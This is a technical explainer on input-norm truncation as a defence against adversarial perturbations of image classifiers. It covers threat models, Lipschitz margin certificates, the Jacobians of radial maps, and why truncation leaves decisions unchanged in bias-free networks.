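# Input-norm truncation as a defence against adversarial perturbations

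## What is input-norm truncation, and what is it meant to stop?

Input-norm truncation is a preprocessing step for neural networks that classify images or other numerical inputs. If the length of the input vector exceeds a fixed limit, the step scales the whole vector down to that limit. It is meant to stop attacks that add a small, carefully chosen disturbance to an image to make the network misclassify it, since shrinking the image also shrinks the disturbance. No paper seems to have proposed and tested this operation at the input under this name. The evidence comes from related experiments, which limit the length of vectors inside a network or set small input values to zero, and from mathematical arguments about how a network's output scales with its input.

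### Adversarial perturbations and why they work

A network receives an image as a vector of numbers. For a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, the vector x has 10,000 coordinates, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A norm measures the size of a vector. The Euclidean or l2 norm, written ‖x‖, is ordinary length, √(x₁² + x₂² + …). The l∞ norm, or max norm, is the largest absolute value among the coordinates. A change of ε in each of d coordinates has l∞ norm ε and Euclidean norm ε√d, a case of the general conversion rule in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018). On the 100-by-100 image, a change of 0.01 at every pixel has l∞ norm 0.01 and Euclidean norm 1.

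A classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the gap between the highest score and the second highest. An adversarial perturbation is a small vector δ that changes the predicted class when added to an input x. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the systematic study of the problem to two groups. Biggio and colleagues evaded trained classifiers by framing the attack as a minimisation problem. Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example".

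The standard explanation of adversarial perturbations is linear and comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). Suppose a classifier multiplies each input coordinate by a fixed weight and adds up the products, s = w·x, choosing class A if the sum is positive and class B if it is negative. A perturbation η changes the sum by w·η. If the attacker may move each coordinate by at most ε, the most harmful perturbation moves every coordinate by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. With n coordinates and weights of average magnitude m, this changes the sum by εmn, which grows in proportion to n even though the perturbation's l∞ norm stays at ε.

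Suppose all 10,000 weights for the small image are +0.01 or −0.01, and the clean image scores 0.5, which puts it in class A. If each pixel moves by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1, to −0.5, and the label flips. A change of 0.01 is about two and a half steps on the 255-step scale of an ordinary digital image. Random changes of 0.01 up or down in each pixel mostly cancel, so they typically move the score by only about 0.01, a hundredth as much.

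Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common designs behave linearly enough for the same recipe to work. Their fast gradient sign method computes how the network's training loss changes with each pixel, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. On MNIST handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, a shallow classifier misclassified 99.9% of the attacked images and a deeper network 89.4%. This ε is far larger than the one in the worked case, but people can still recognise the digits, which are nearly pure black and white. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) adds the statistical point that a model can reach high accuracy by summing many features that are each only weakly predictive of the class, and an attacker can then push all of them the wrong way at once.

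### What the attacker knows and may change

A robustness claim only makes sense with a threat model, which states what the attacker knows and how they may change the input. A perturbation budget usually limits these changes to a maximum size, measured in a stated norm. If a defence rescales its inputs, the budget has to apply to the input before rescaling. Otherwise the defender could report better robustness just by changing the units.

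In a white-box setting, the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights. *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) used a weaker, grey-box setting, in which the attacker knows the architecture and weights but not that the network has a defence. An adaptive attack is the hardest test because the attacker knows the defence in full and designs the perturbation to get through it.

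Norm budgets are a convention, which *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the early field, describes as a good way to formalise games for basic research. It also warns that real attackers need not respect them. A model trained to withstand l∞ perturbations can fail against perturbations limited in the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. When the defence is norm truncation, the obvious way to change the rules is to let the attacker alter the input's length.

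The robust radius of an input is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the decision. For a linear classifier, it equals the score divided by a norm of the weights. In the worked case, it is 0.5 in the Euclidean norm and 0.005 in the l∞ norm. For a deep network, computing it exactly is usually infeasible. A successful attack gives an upper bound, because the radius can't be larger than a perturbation that works. Zhao stresses that a failed attack gives no bound, because the search may have missed a better perturbation. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can succeed.

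### The margin guarantee

The simplest certificate uses the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio of output change to input change. For a vector of class scores F(x) this means

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs. The constant is local if the inequality only has to hold over a limited region. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, derived from it the guarantee that much later work relies on: if

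margin ≥ √2 · L · ‖δ‖,

then the perturbation δ cannot overturn the prediction. Equivalently, the robust radius is at least margin/(√2 L).

A perturbation of length ‖δ‖ moves the vector of scores by at most L‖δ‖. For a given length of movement, the gap between two classes shrinks most when the leading score falls and the runner-up rises by the same amount a. This movement has length √2·a and closes the gap by 2a, which is √2 times its length, so the gap shrinks by at most √2·L‖δ‖. The factor depends on the norm. *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (Abuduweili and Liu, 2024) gives the general form, in which the factor for l∞ perturbations is 2 and L is also defined for that norm.

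In the worked case, let the two classes have scores s/2 and −s/2. The margin is then 0.5, L is 1/√2, and the guaranteed radius is 0.5, exactly the true one. Deep networks rarely give such a tight result. Engineers usually bound L by multiplying the constants of the separate layers. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove this rule for any composition of functions in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, but the product tends to be far too large. For a network trained in the ordinary way, Tsuzuku and colleagues computed a bound about 40 times the constant they estimated from the steepest gradients they could find.

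The guarantee depends on both the margin and L, so neither means much alone. Brau and colleagues point out that an ordinary network may have a larger margin at a given image than a network built to have a small L, and still lose it within a much shorter distance. The guarantee does not concern correctness, so if the network misclassifies the clean image, the certificate shows only that it misclassifies nearby images too.

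### The truncation map

Norm truncation applies the map

T(x) = min(1, r/‖x‖) x

to every input, where r is the truncation radius. If ‖x‖ is at most r, the factor equals 1 and the input passes unchanged. If ‖x‖ is larger, the factor r/‖x‖ lies below 1 and the result has length exactly r. With r = 1, the vector (3, 4), of length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4), of length 0.5, stays as it is. Every output lies in the ball of radius r around the origin, for r = 1 the unit ball, and a vector's direction never changes. Uniform scaling is a different operation, since it multiplies all inputs by one common factor. Truncation picks the factor separately for each input.

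The intuition is that an image's content lies mostly in its direction, meaning the ratios between its pixels. Dividing every pixel by 50 makes a picture very dark but preserves those ratios, and turning up the brightness restores it. If a network's decision depends mainly on the ratios, truncation should reduce accuracy only slightly. It also shrinks the perturbation. A 100-by-100 image with pixels at 0.5 has length 50, so with r = 1 the length-1 perturbation that flipped the label reaches the network with a length of about 0.02. This reduces the term L‖δ‖ in the margin guarantee. But the clean image shrinks too, and its margin may shrink with it, which could offset the gain.

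Attackers also use the map T. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard strong attack, repeatedly takes a small step that raises the network's loss, then projects the accumulated perturbation δ back inside the budget. When the budget is a Euclidean length ε, this projection is T with r = ε, applied to δ instead of to the image.

"Truncation" can also refer to a dead zone, which sets every coordinate smaller in size than a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. A dead zone acts on each coordinate separately, whereas norm truncation acts on the length of the whole vector. With a threshold of 0.35, a dead zone turns (0.3, 0.4) into (0, 0.4) and leaves (3, 4) unchanged. Of these two vectors, norm truncation with r = 1 changes only (3, 4). A dead zone also has a different purpose. It is used in the hope that many tiny adversarial changes will fall below the threshold and be removed.

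Two other operations have similar names. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022) uses "truncation" for a modified product of weights and inputs in a network's first layer, which defends against attackers who change only a few coordinates. In most work on images, "clipping" means forcing each pixel back into its valid range after a perturbation. *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (2020) notes that this generally reduces the effective size of random noise, so a naive noise attack does not use its whole budget. Clipping changes only pixels pushed past black or white, so a mid-grey pixel keeps its full perturbation.

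### Earlier defences that transform the input

Norm truncation belongs to a family of defences that alter a network's input and leave the network unchanged. Guo and colleagues called such defences model-agnostic and wrote the prediction as h(g(x)), where g transforms the image and h classifies the result. They tried five transformations on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes: cropping and rescaling, reducing the number of brightness levels, JPEG compression, rebuilding the image smoothly from a random subset of its pixels (total variance minimisation), and rebuilding it from patches of clean photographs (quilting). Against grey-box attackers, averaging the predictions over 30 random crops gave the right label for 40 to 60% of attacked images, compared with 76% for the same network on clean images. Total variance minimisation and quilting gave 30 to 40%. Guo and colleagues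 attributed the strength of these two methods to randomness and to steps without usable gradients, which make it hard to optimise a perturbation through the defence.

Attackers can get around those obstacles by replacing a step that has no gradient with a smooth approximation when computing the attack, and by averaging gradients over many random draws. According to Tsuzuku and colleagues, soon after ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, announced its accepted papers, Athalye and colleagues showed that many of the defences in them did not adequately protect networks. *DRIFT* (2025) found similar weaknesses when it tested JPEG compression and BaRT, a defence built from random image transformations, against adaptive attacks on four image classifiers. Robust accuracy, the share of attacked images still classified correctly, fell close to zero on all four. *DRIFT* also proposes its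 own defence and reports 60.19% robust accuracy for it in one such test, but this figure should be treated as provisional because many earlier defences turned out to be weaker than claimed.

Current work has largely moved to diffusion purifiers, which add noise to the input and then remove it with a generative image model, in the hope of removing the perturbation too. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, placed one in front of an AI agent that picks products from web-shop pages. Against attackers unaware of the defence, the agent chose correctly on 85.0% of attacked pages, compared with at most 40.0% for JPEG compression, coarser brightness levels or added noise at settings that reduced accuracy on clean pages no more than the purifier did. They also cite earlier results in which JPEG compression cut an attack's success rate from 93.3% to 21.6%, but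 optimising the attack through the compression brought it back to 53.3%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) confirms that purifiers protect against ordinary PGD, but finds that perturbations optimised against one purifier also get through others.

Norm truncation is much simpler than any of these. It involves no randomness, and its gradient exists everywhere except at inputs of length r, so an attacker who knows about it can optimise through it with standard tools. Any real protection therefore has to come from shrinking the input.

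## How much of a perturbation survives the shrinking?

A perturbation can change an input's length, its direction, or both, and norm truncation affects the two changes very differently. An input x has length ρ = ‖x‖, and u = x/ρ is the unit vector in its direction. A perturbation δ is the sum of a radial part (u·δ)u, which lies along x, and a tangential part δ − (u·δ)u, which is perpendicular to x. On a raw image, a radial change multiplies every pixel by the same factor, like a longer or shorter exposure, while a tangential change alters the ratios between pixels.

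Most perturbations of large images are almost entirely tangential, because a space of d dimensions has one radial direction and d − 1 tangential ones. A random perturbation of a 10,000-pixel image typically has a radial part only a hundredth as long as the whole. The perturbation that fooled the linear classifier with weights of ±0.01 had length 1 and pointed exactly opposite to the weight vector. On a mid-grey image of length 50 with a score of 0.5, its radial part also has a hundredth of its length, 0.5/50 = 0.01.

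### The Jacobian of a map that changes only length

The Jacobian is the matrix of a map's first derivatives. Multiplying it by a small perturbation gives approximately the change in the output. All the maps compared here have the form g(x) = f(ρ)u, so they keep the input's direction u and replace its length ρ with f(ρ).

*Analytic Bijections for Smooth and Interpretable Normalizing Flows* (2026), a paper on generative models built from invertible maps, derives the Jacobian of this whole family with the product rule. The derivative of the length ρ is u, and the derivative of the direction u is (I − uuᵀ)/ρ. Here I is the identity matrix, and uuᵀ is the matrix that keeps only the radial part of a vector. Sorted by direction, the result is

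J = f′(ρ) uuᵀ + (f(ρ)/ρ)(I − uuᵀ).

The map therefore multiplies the radial part of a small perturbation by f′(ρ) and the tangential part by f(ρ)/ρ. If the input moves outward by a small distance t, the output length changes by f′(ρ)t. If the input moves sideways by t, both it and the output turn through an angle of about t/ρ. The output is at distance f(ρ) from the origin, so it moves by f(ρ)t/ρ. The larger of the two factors (in absolute value) is the local Lipschitz constant of the map at x.

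Every map in the family scales the image and the tangential part of a perturbation by the same factor, f(ρ)/ρ, so the tangential part stays the same size relative to the image. If it is 2% of the image's length before the map, it is still 2% afterwards. Only the radial part can become smaller relative to the image.

Uniform scaling, f(ρ) = cρ, is the simplest case. Both factors equal c, and the Jacobian is c times the identity matrix. The map multiplies perturbations and the differences between images of different classes by the same c. A network can undo this exactly by dividing its first-layer weights by c, so the smaller perturbation does not by itself make the decision safer.

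### Norm truncation

Under truncation, f(ρ) = ρ inside the ball of radius r, so both factors equal 1 and every small perturbation passes through unchanged. Outside the ball, f(ρ) = r. Its derivative is zero, so the radial part of the perturbation disappears, while the tangential part shrinks to r/ρ of its length.

Take r = 1 and x = (3, 4), which has length 5. Truncation sends x to (0.6, 0.8).

- The perturbation (0.4, −0.3) has length 0.5 and is purely tangential, since 3 × 0.4 − 4 × 0.3 = 0. The perturbed input (3.4, 3.7) has length 5.025 and goes to about (0.677, 0.736). The output has moved by 0.0996, very close to the 0.1 that the factor 1/5 predicts.
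- The perturbation (0.3, 0.4) also has length 0.5 but is purely radial. The perturbed input (3.3, 4.4) goes to (0.6, 0.8), exactly where the clean input went, so nothing of the perturbation remains.
- The sum of the two, (0.7, 0.1), has length 0.71 and moves the output by only 0.091. This is less than the tangential part achieves alone, because the outward push makes the input longer and the same sideways step then turns it through a smaller angle.

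The Jacobian is only a first approximation, but outside the ball there is also an exact formula. For two inputs x and x′ with lengths ρ and ρ′, both at least r, the law of cosines gives

‖T(x) − T(x′)‖² = r² · (‖x − x′‖² − (ρ − ρ′)²) / (ρρ′).

The numerator is the squared distance between the inputs minus the part due to their difference in length. The denominator grows with the inputs' lengths, so longer inputs receive more damping.

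Truncation removes the radial part of a perturbation only while the perturbed input stays outside the ball of radius r. The truncation map has a kink at inputs of length exactly r, so it has no Jacobian there. For example, with r = 1 and x = (0.6, 0.8), truncation completely removes the outward perturbation (0.06, 0.08) but leaves the inward perturbation (−0.06, −0.08) at its full length of 0.1.

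The amount of damping depends on how r compares with the lengths of real inputs. An all-white 100-by-100 image has length 100, and the mid-grey one has length 50. With r = 1, an image fits inside the ball only if its root-mean-square pixel value is at most 0.01, which is almost black. Truncation then gives nearly every photograph the same length, and a tangential perturbation of the mid-grey image shrinks to a fiftieth of its size. With r = 50, the mid-grey image passes unchanged, and a tangential perturbation of the white image keeps half its length. Strong damping therefore requires a radius far below the usual input length, which also makes the map discard nearly all information about overall brightness.

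Other papers use T's formula for different purposes. *Data-proximal null-space networks for inverse problems* (Frikel, Göppel and Haltmeier, 2023) calls it radial clipping and, when reconstructing images from incomplete measurements, uses it to limit how far a network's corrections may depart from the measured data. *Clipped Hyperbolic Classifiers Are Super-Hyperbolic Classifiers* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2021) applies it to feature vectors inside a network.

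### Truncation never enlarges a Euclidean distance

The two factors of truncation never exceed 1, which suggests that the map cannot move two inputs further apart. A short geometric proof confirms this for perturbations of any size, including those that cross the edge of the ball. The proof uses the fact that T(x) is the projection of x onto the ball, i.e. the point of the ball nearest to x.

Let p = T(x) and p′ = T(x′). If x lies outside the ball, the difference x − p points straight outward, and no point of the ball reaches further in that direction than p. It follows that

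(x − p)·(p′ − p) ≤ 0.

If x lies inside the ball, then x = p and the left side is zero. The same inequality holds with the two inputs exchanged. Adding the two versions and rearranging gives

‖p − p′‖² ≤ (p − p′)·(x − x′).

The right side is at most ‖p − p′‖ ‖x − x′‖. Dividing by ‖p − p′‖ gives ‖p − p′‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖, so the Lipschitz constant of truncation is at most 1. It equals 1 because truncation does not change distances inside the ball.

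The argument works for projection onto any closed convex set, meaning a set that includes its edge and contains the straight line between any two of its points. *ScoreShield* (2026), a paper on releasing similarity scores privately, proves the general result and applies it to clipping each coordinate to the range from −1 to 1. Clipping pixels to their valid range is therefore safe in the same sense. A dead zone lacks this guarantee because its output jumps at the threshold.

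Truncation is useful for certifying a network that has Lipschitz constant L on the ball of radius r but is much steeper elsewhere. With truncation in front, the combined system has a Lipschitz constant of at most L everywhere, because the network never receives an input from outside the ball. At an input of length ρ > r, the local constant is at most L·r/ρ. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) uses this construction with r = 2 in a proof to extend a bound from the ball to the whole space.

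All of this concerns Euclidean distance. Many attacks instead have an l∞ budget, which limits the change to each pixel, and truncation can enlarge an l∞ distance. For example, a 10,000-pixel image with one white pixel at 1 and all the others at 0.01 has a length of about 1.414, so truncation with r = 1 reduces the white pixel to 0.707. If an attacker raises every dark pixel by 0.001, the image's length grows to 1.487, and truncation reduces the white pixel to 0.673. The white pixel, which the attacker did not alter, therefore differs by 0.034 after truncation, 34 times the largest change the attacker made. The Euclidean size of the perturbation still falls from 0.1 to 0.048, consistent with the proof.

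Such a large effect occurs only when an image has a few bright pixels against a dark background. On an evenly lit image, truncation multiplies the l∞ norm of the worst small perturbation by at most 2r/ρ. For the mid-grey image of length 50 with r = 1, this bound is 0.04.

### A smooth version

Replacing the sharp limit with a smooth curve removes the kink at the edge of the ball. A common choice is tanh(ρ)u, where tanh (the hyperbolic tangent) rises from 0 and levels off towards 1, so the output always lies inside the unit ball.

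The radial factor is the derivative of tanh. Luo and colleagues show that it equals 1 − tanh²(ρ) and reaches its maximum of 1 at zero. The tangential factor is tanh(ρ)/ρ, which also approaches 1 for very short inputs and decreases as the inputs get longer. Neither factor exceeds 1, so this map cannot enlarge a Euclidean distance either.

| Input length ρ | Radial part that passes | Tangential part that passes |
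|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 79% | 92% |
| 1 | 42% | 76% |
| 2 | 7% | 48% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 20% |

For an input of length 0.5, truncation with r = 1 leaves every small perturbation unchanged, whereas the smooth map shrinks both the perturbation and the clean input. For long inputs the two maps are nearly identical. At x = (3, 4), the smooth map again shrinks the tangential perturbation (0.4, −0.3) to length 0.1, and it shrinks the radial perturbation (0.3, 0.4) to less than 0.0001. For an image of length 50, tanh(50) differs from 1 by less than 10⁻⁴³, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds away. The smooth map is mathematically invertible, but in practice it erases the length of such an image just as truncation does.

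Researchers have also used this map on a network's internal vectors. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (Bird, 2026) proposes functions of the form f(ρ)u as the nonlinear step between layers. Rotating the input of such a function only rotates its output, which lets researchers add or remove neurons with little effect on what the network computes. Bird names tanh as one option but warns that a function that works well on single coordinates may not work well on lengths. The "squash" function of capsule networks also has the form f(ρ)u.

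Networks that use hyperbolic geometry often apply sharp truncation to ordinary feature vectors before a version of the tanh map carries them into a ball. Guo, Wang and colleagues added truncation because training pushed the features towards the edge of the ball, where the gradients vanish. The damping factors explain part of the problem, since the same Jacobian multiplies perturbations on the forward pass and gradients on the backward pass.

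*Hyperbolic Vision Transformers* (Ermolov, Mirvakhabova et al., 2022) uses the same combination for image retrieval, with r = 2.3 and a wider ball of radius about 3.2. At these settings, the tanh map passes about 61% of a radial change at the truncation limit. Without truncation, it would pass about 0.7% for a feature vector of length 10.

### A power of the length

The power map ‖x‖^(k−1) x, with k above 1, changes an input's length from ρ to ρ^k. It shrinks inputs shorter than 1, leaves those of length 1 unchanged and enlarges longer ones. It multiplies a small radial perturbation by kρ^(k−1) and a small tangential one by ρ^(k−1).

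With k = 2, the map multiplies small radial perturbations by 2ρ and small tangential ones by ρ, where ρ is the input's length. At length 0.1, the map keeps 20% of a radial perturbation and 10% of a tangential one. At length 0.5, radial perturbations pass in full, and between 0.5 and 1 the map enlarges them even though it shrinks the input. In general, the map shrinks small radial perturbations only when the input is shorter than k^(−1/(k−1)), which is about 0.58 for k = 3.

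Outside the unit ball, the power map lengthens inputs instead of shortening them. With k = 2, the input (3, 4) goes to (15, 20). A tangential perturbation of length 0.5 grows to about 2.5, and an outward radial one of the same length grows to 5.25. Anyone using the map as a defence would first have to ensure that all inputs lie inside the unit ball. Even then, the radial perturbation would be about k times as large relative to the image as it was relative to the input.

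### Full normalisation

Full normalisation, x/‖x‖, gives every nonzero input a length of 1. Its radial factor is zero and its tangential factor is 1/ρ. For inputs of length 1 or more, it is the same as truncation at r = 1. Truncation leaves shorter inputs unchanged, while normalisation stretches them and their perturbations.

The vector (0.03, 0.04) has the same direction as (3, 4) but a length of only 0.05. Normalisation multiplies small tangential perturbations of it by 20, so (0.004, −0.003), which has a length of 0.005, becomes about 0.1 long. This factor grows without limit as the input approaches zero. Two almost black images with different patterns of faint noise can therefore end up far apart, and an entirely black image cannot be normalised.

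*LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) presents a certified measure of how similar two images look. The certificate requires feature vectors of length 1 from a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, but dividing each vector by its length could raise the constant wherever the vector is short. Ghazanfari and colleagues instead added a fixed vector to each one, intended to lift its length above 1, and then truncated the result to the unit ball. If a vector was still too short, the system gave no answer. This did not happen for any sample in NIGHT, the dataset of human similarity judgements they used for testing.

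The table gives the factors for small perturbations, with ρ for the length of the input before the map.

| Map | Radial factor | Tangential factor | What it damps | Where it damps nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform scaling, cx with c below 1 | c | c | Everything equally, including the image | Nowhere, but perturbations keep their size relative to the image |
| Norm truncation, radius r | 1 inside the ball, 0 outside | 1 inside, r/ρ outside | Perturbations of inputs longer than r | Inside the ball |
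| Smooth map, tanh(ρ)u | 1 − tanh²(ρ) | tanh(ρ)/ρ | All perturbations, most strongly for long inputs | Only at ρ = 0, though damping is weak for short inputs |
| Power map, k above 1 | kρ^(k−1) | ρ^(k−1) | Perturbations of short inputs | Radial: from ρ = k^(−1/(k−1)) upwards. Tangential: from ρ = 1 upwards. It enlarges beyond these lengths |
| Full normalisation, x/‖x‖ | 0 | 1/ρ | Radial changes at every length, tangential ones when ρ is above 1 | Tangential: at ρ = 1 and below. It enlarges below 1 |

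## Does a smaller change in the output make the decision safer?

Norm truncation shortens perturbations, but this helps only if the margin shrinks less than the perturbation's effect does. In a network without bias terms, truncation shrinks both by the same factor, so no decision changes. This is the main theoretical objection to the defence. Biases and limits on the weights weaken this objection, but mostly not in ways that make the classifier more useful.

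### Why nothing changes in a network without biases

A bias is a constant that a layer adds to a neuron's weighted sum of inputs. Without biases, the usual layers of an image classifier pass a positive factor c straight through, as Geng, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias*, show layer by layer. Multiplying the input of a convolution or a fully connected layer by c multiplies its weighted sums by c. The same holds for ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Pooling takes the largest or the average value in a small patch, and both grow by c. A skip connection adds two quantities that have each grown by c. For the whole network, therefore,

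F(cx) = c F(x) for every c > 0.

More generally, a network is homogeneous of degree m if F(cx) = cᵐ F(x) with m above 0. ReLU networks without biases have m = 1, and squaring the output of one ReLU layer would give m = 2.

Truncation multiplies an input by a(x) = min(1, r/‖x‖), which is positive for every nonzero x. It follows that

F(T(x)) = a(x)ᵐ F(x).

Truncation multiplies all class scores of x by the same positive factor, so the highest score stays the highest. The equation also holds for the perturbed input x + δ, whose factor may differ slightly but is also positive. A perturbation therefore changes the decision with truncation exactly when it changes the decision without it. Truncation leaves the robust radius unchanged in every norm, and the proof involves no approximation. An attacker can compute the perturbation on the undefended network without knowing about the defence.

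Multiplying an input by a positive number never changes the class a homogeneous network assigns to it, so the inputs in each class form a cone with its tip at the origin. Truncation moves an input along its ray towards the origin, which keeps it in the same cone. The proof also covers the smooth tanh map, the power map and full normalisation, because they too move inputs along their rays.

Suppose the leading class is ahead by 0.4 and a perturbation shifts the gap by 0.5 against it. The gap becomes −0.1 and the label flips. If the original gap and the shift are both scaled to a tenth, they become 0.04 and 0.05, so the new gap is −0.01 and the label still flips. Truncation may scale the perturbed image by a slightly different factor, for example 0.099 instead of 0.1, but the gap is then −0.0099 and the label still flips.

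The same thing happens to the linear classifier with weights of ±0.01, which has no bias. For the mid-grey image, truncation with r = 1 changes the clean score from 0.5 to 0.01 and the attacked score from −0.5 to about −0.01, so the attack works as before.

### Margin and Lipschitz constant shrink together

The margin guarantee gives a robust radius of at least margin/(√2 L). Uniform scaling by c multiplies a homogeneous network's scores, and the differences between them, by cᵐ. The margin and the matching Lipschitz constant L both change by this factor, so the guaranteed radius stays the same. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) likewise point out in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* that rescaling a network's output changes its Lipschitz constant but not its predictions or its vulnerability.

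After truncation, the certified radius depends on whether the formula uses the global or the local constant. A bias-free ReLU network has the same slopes at x and at cx for any c > 0, so its steepest slope also occurs arbitrarily close to the origin, inside the ball. Truncation therefore cannot lower the network's global constant, but it does lower the margin of every input it shortens. For the mid-grey image, the margin falls from 0.5 to 0.01 while the global constant stays at 1/√2, so the certified radius also falls from 0.5 to 0.01. The local constant around the image is about 50 times smaller than the global one, and using it brings the certified radius back to about 0.5. The true robust radius is 0.5 throughout, so reporting only the smaller local constant would wrongly suggest a fiftyfold improvement.

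### Biases pull inputs towards a default class

Biases prevent the cancellation because they do not shrink with the input. For example, a classifier with a single input x might choose class A when the score x − 0.5 is positive and class B when it is negative. Uniform scaling with c = 0.1 changes the score to 0.1x − 0.5, which moves the boundary from x = 0.5 to x = 5.

| Input | Class before | Robust radius before | Class after | Robust radius after |
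|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B | 0.5 | B | 5 |
| 2 | A | 1.5 | B | 3 |
| 6 | A | 5.5 | A | 1 |

The input 0 becomes ten times as robust. The input 2 also has a larger robust radius, but it is given the wrong label. The input 6 keeps its label but loses most of its robust radius. Scaling has moved the boundary away from the origin, which enlarges class B at the expense of class A.

Deep ReLU networks behave in the same way. Because c can be factored out of each layer in turn, multiplying the input by c gives the same scores, up to a common positive factor, as dividing every bias in the network by c. Shrinking the input tenfold therefore has the same effect as making every bias ten times larger. Truncation multiplies the effective biases by ‖x‖/r, so they are largest for the longest inputs. Many image pipelines also subtract an average pixel value before the first layer. If this step comes after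 truncation, it acts as another bias.

For very small inputs, the scores depend almost entirely on the biases and are close to those for an entirely black image. The class with the highest score for a black image is the default class. A truncation radius can be so small that every input receives this label. In the one-number example, truncation with r = 0.2 limits the score to between −0.7 and −0.3, so the classifier labels every input B. No perturbation can change its decision, because the decision no longer depends on the input.

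Every truncated input lies within distance r of the origin. If the default class has margin M₀ at the origin and L is the Lipschitz constant on the ball, the margin guarantee implies that every input gets the default label when r is below M₀/(√2 L), which is 0.5 in the example. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* defines vulnerability as the probability that some allowed perturbation changes the predicted class. A classifier that always gives the same answer has zero vulnerability by this definition, so the figure means little without the classifier's accuracy.

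Geng and colleagues measured how quickly a network with biases loses accuracy as images get darker. They trained networks with and without biases in the same way, then multiplied the test images by factors as small as 0.0001. The table gives accuracy in per cent. CIFAR-100 is a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

| Network | Factor 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.01 | Without biases, every factor |
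|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 88.12 | 87.07 | 79.52 | 42.84 | 16.34 | 88.27 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 67.62 | 19.86 | 4.16 | 1.06 | 1.01 | 67.33 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 75.37 | 66.72 | 47.27 | 3.39 | 0.21 | 73.82 |

At a factor of 0.001, the ImageNet network with biases had an accuracy of 0.10%, the same as giving one fixed answer every time on 1,000 equally common classes. Geng and colleagues also gave an all-zero image to widely used models, including ResNets and vision transformers, and found that they gave particular classes much higher probability than others. Their bias-free networks gave all classes equal probability for the same image.

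These experiments scaled inputs uniformly and included no attacks, so they measure only the loss of accuracy. That loss is severe at the scaling factors required for strong damping. Truncating a mid-grey 100-by-100 image to length 1 multiplies it by 0.02, and the ImageNet network was already nearly useless at 0.025. Putting truncation with a small radius in front of a trained network with biases is therefore not a workable defence.

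A network with small biases lies between these cases. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns (2019)* points out that ReLU networks near the start of training almost satisfy F(cx) = cF(x), except for inputs very close to the origin. Truncation therefore does almost nothing for these networks until the radius is small enough for the biases to matter. Biases and other nonlinear steps can also help the defender by making a network less sensitive to small inputs, but this depends on the network.

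### Retraining restores the original sensitivity

The obvious way to recover the lost accuracy is to train the network on shrunken images. If every image is scaled by the same factor c, multiplying the first-layer weights by 1/c fully restores the old scores and robust radii. For c = 0.02, these weights have to grow by a factor of 50.

The growth can be spread over several layers. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks (2019)* proves that multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant, leaves the network's function unchanged. In a four-layer network without biases, weights about 2.7 times as large in every layer compensate for c = 0.02.

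Linear regression allows an exact calculation. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, consider a model that predicts a number y as β·x. An attacker who may add a perturbation of Euclidean length δ can raise the squared error to

(|y − β·x| + δ‖β‖)².

Shrinking the inputs by a factor η makes the least-squares weights η times as large and leaves the predictions unchanged. Ribeiro and Schön prove that an attack with budget δ on the shrunken input then does as much damage as an attack with budget ηδ on the original, so scaling the data is equivalent to scaling the attacker's budget.

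Suppose the clean error is 0.2, the weights have length 1, δ is 0.3 and η is 10. If the budget applies to the original input, scaling shrinks the perturbation to 0.03 and increases the length of the weights to 10, so the squared error under attack is (0.2 + 0.3)² = 0.25 both before and after scaling. If the attacker could instead perturb the shrunken input by the full 0.3, the squared error would rise to (0.2 + 3)² = 10.24. Applying the budget to the original input removes this artefact, but shrinking the input then gives no benefit.

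Retraining can undo most of truncation's effect, even though truncation does not scale all inputs by the same factor. If every input is longer than r, truncation places all of them on a sphere of radius r. Changing the radius from 10 to 1 then multiplies every truncated input by 0.1, which retraining can undo. All radii smaller than the length of the shortest input therefore allow the same set of classifiers, so changing the radius within this range does not change the strength of the defence. The only remaining effect of truncation is that the network cannot use overall brightness.

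Training may take a long time to reach weights that compensate for the smaller inputs. In a linear model trained with plain gradient descent, multiplying the inputs by c multiplies the weight gradients by c, and the weights have to move 1/c times as far. At the same learning rate, training therefore needs about 1/c² times as many steps, or 2,500 times as many for c = 0.02. An experiment that trains both networks for the same number of steps could end up comparing a fully trained network with one that still needs training.

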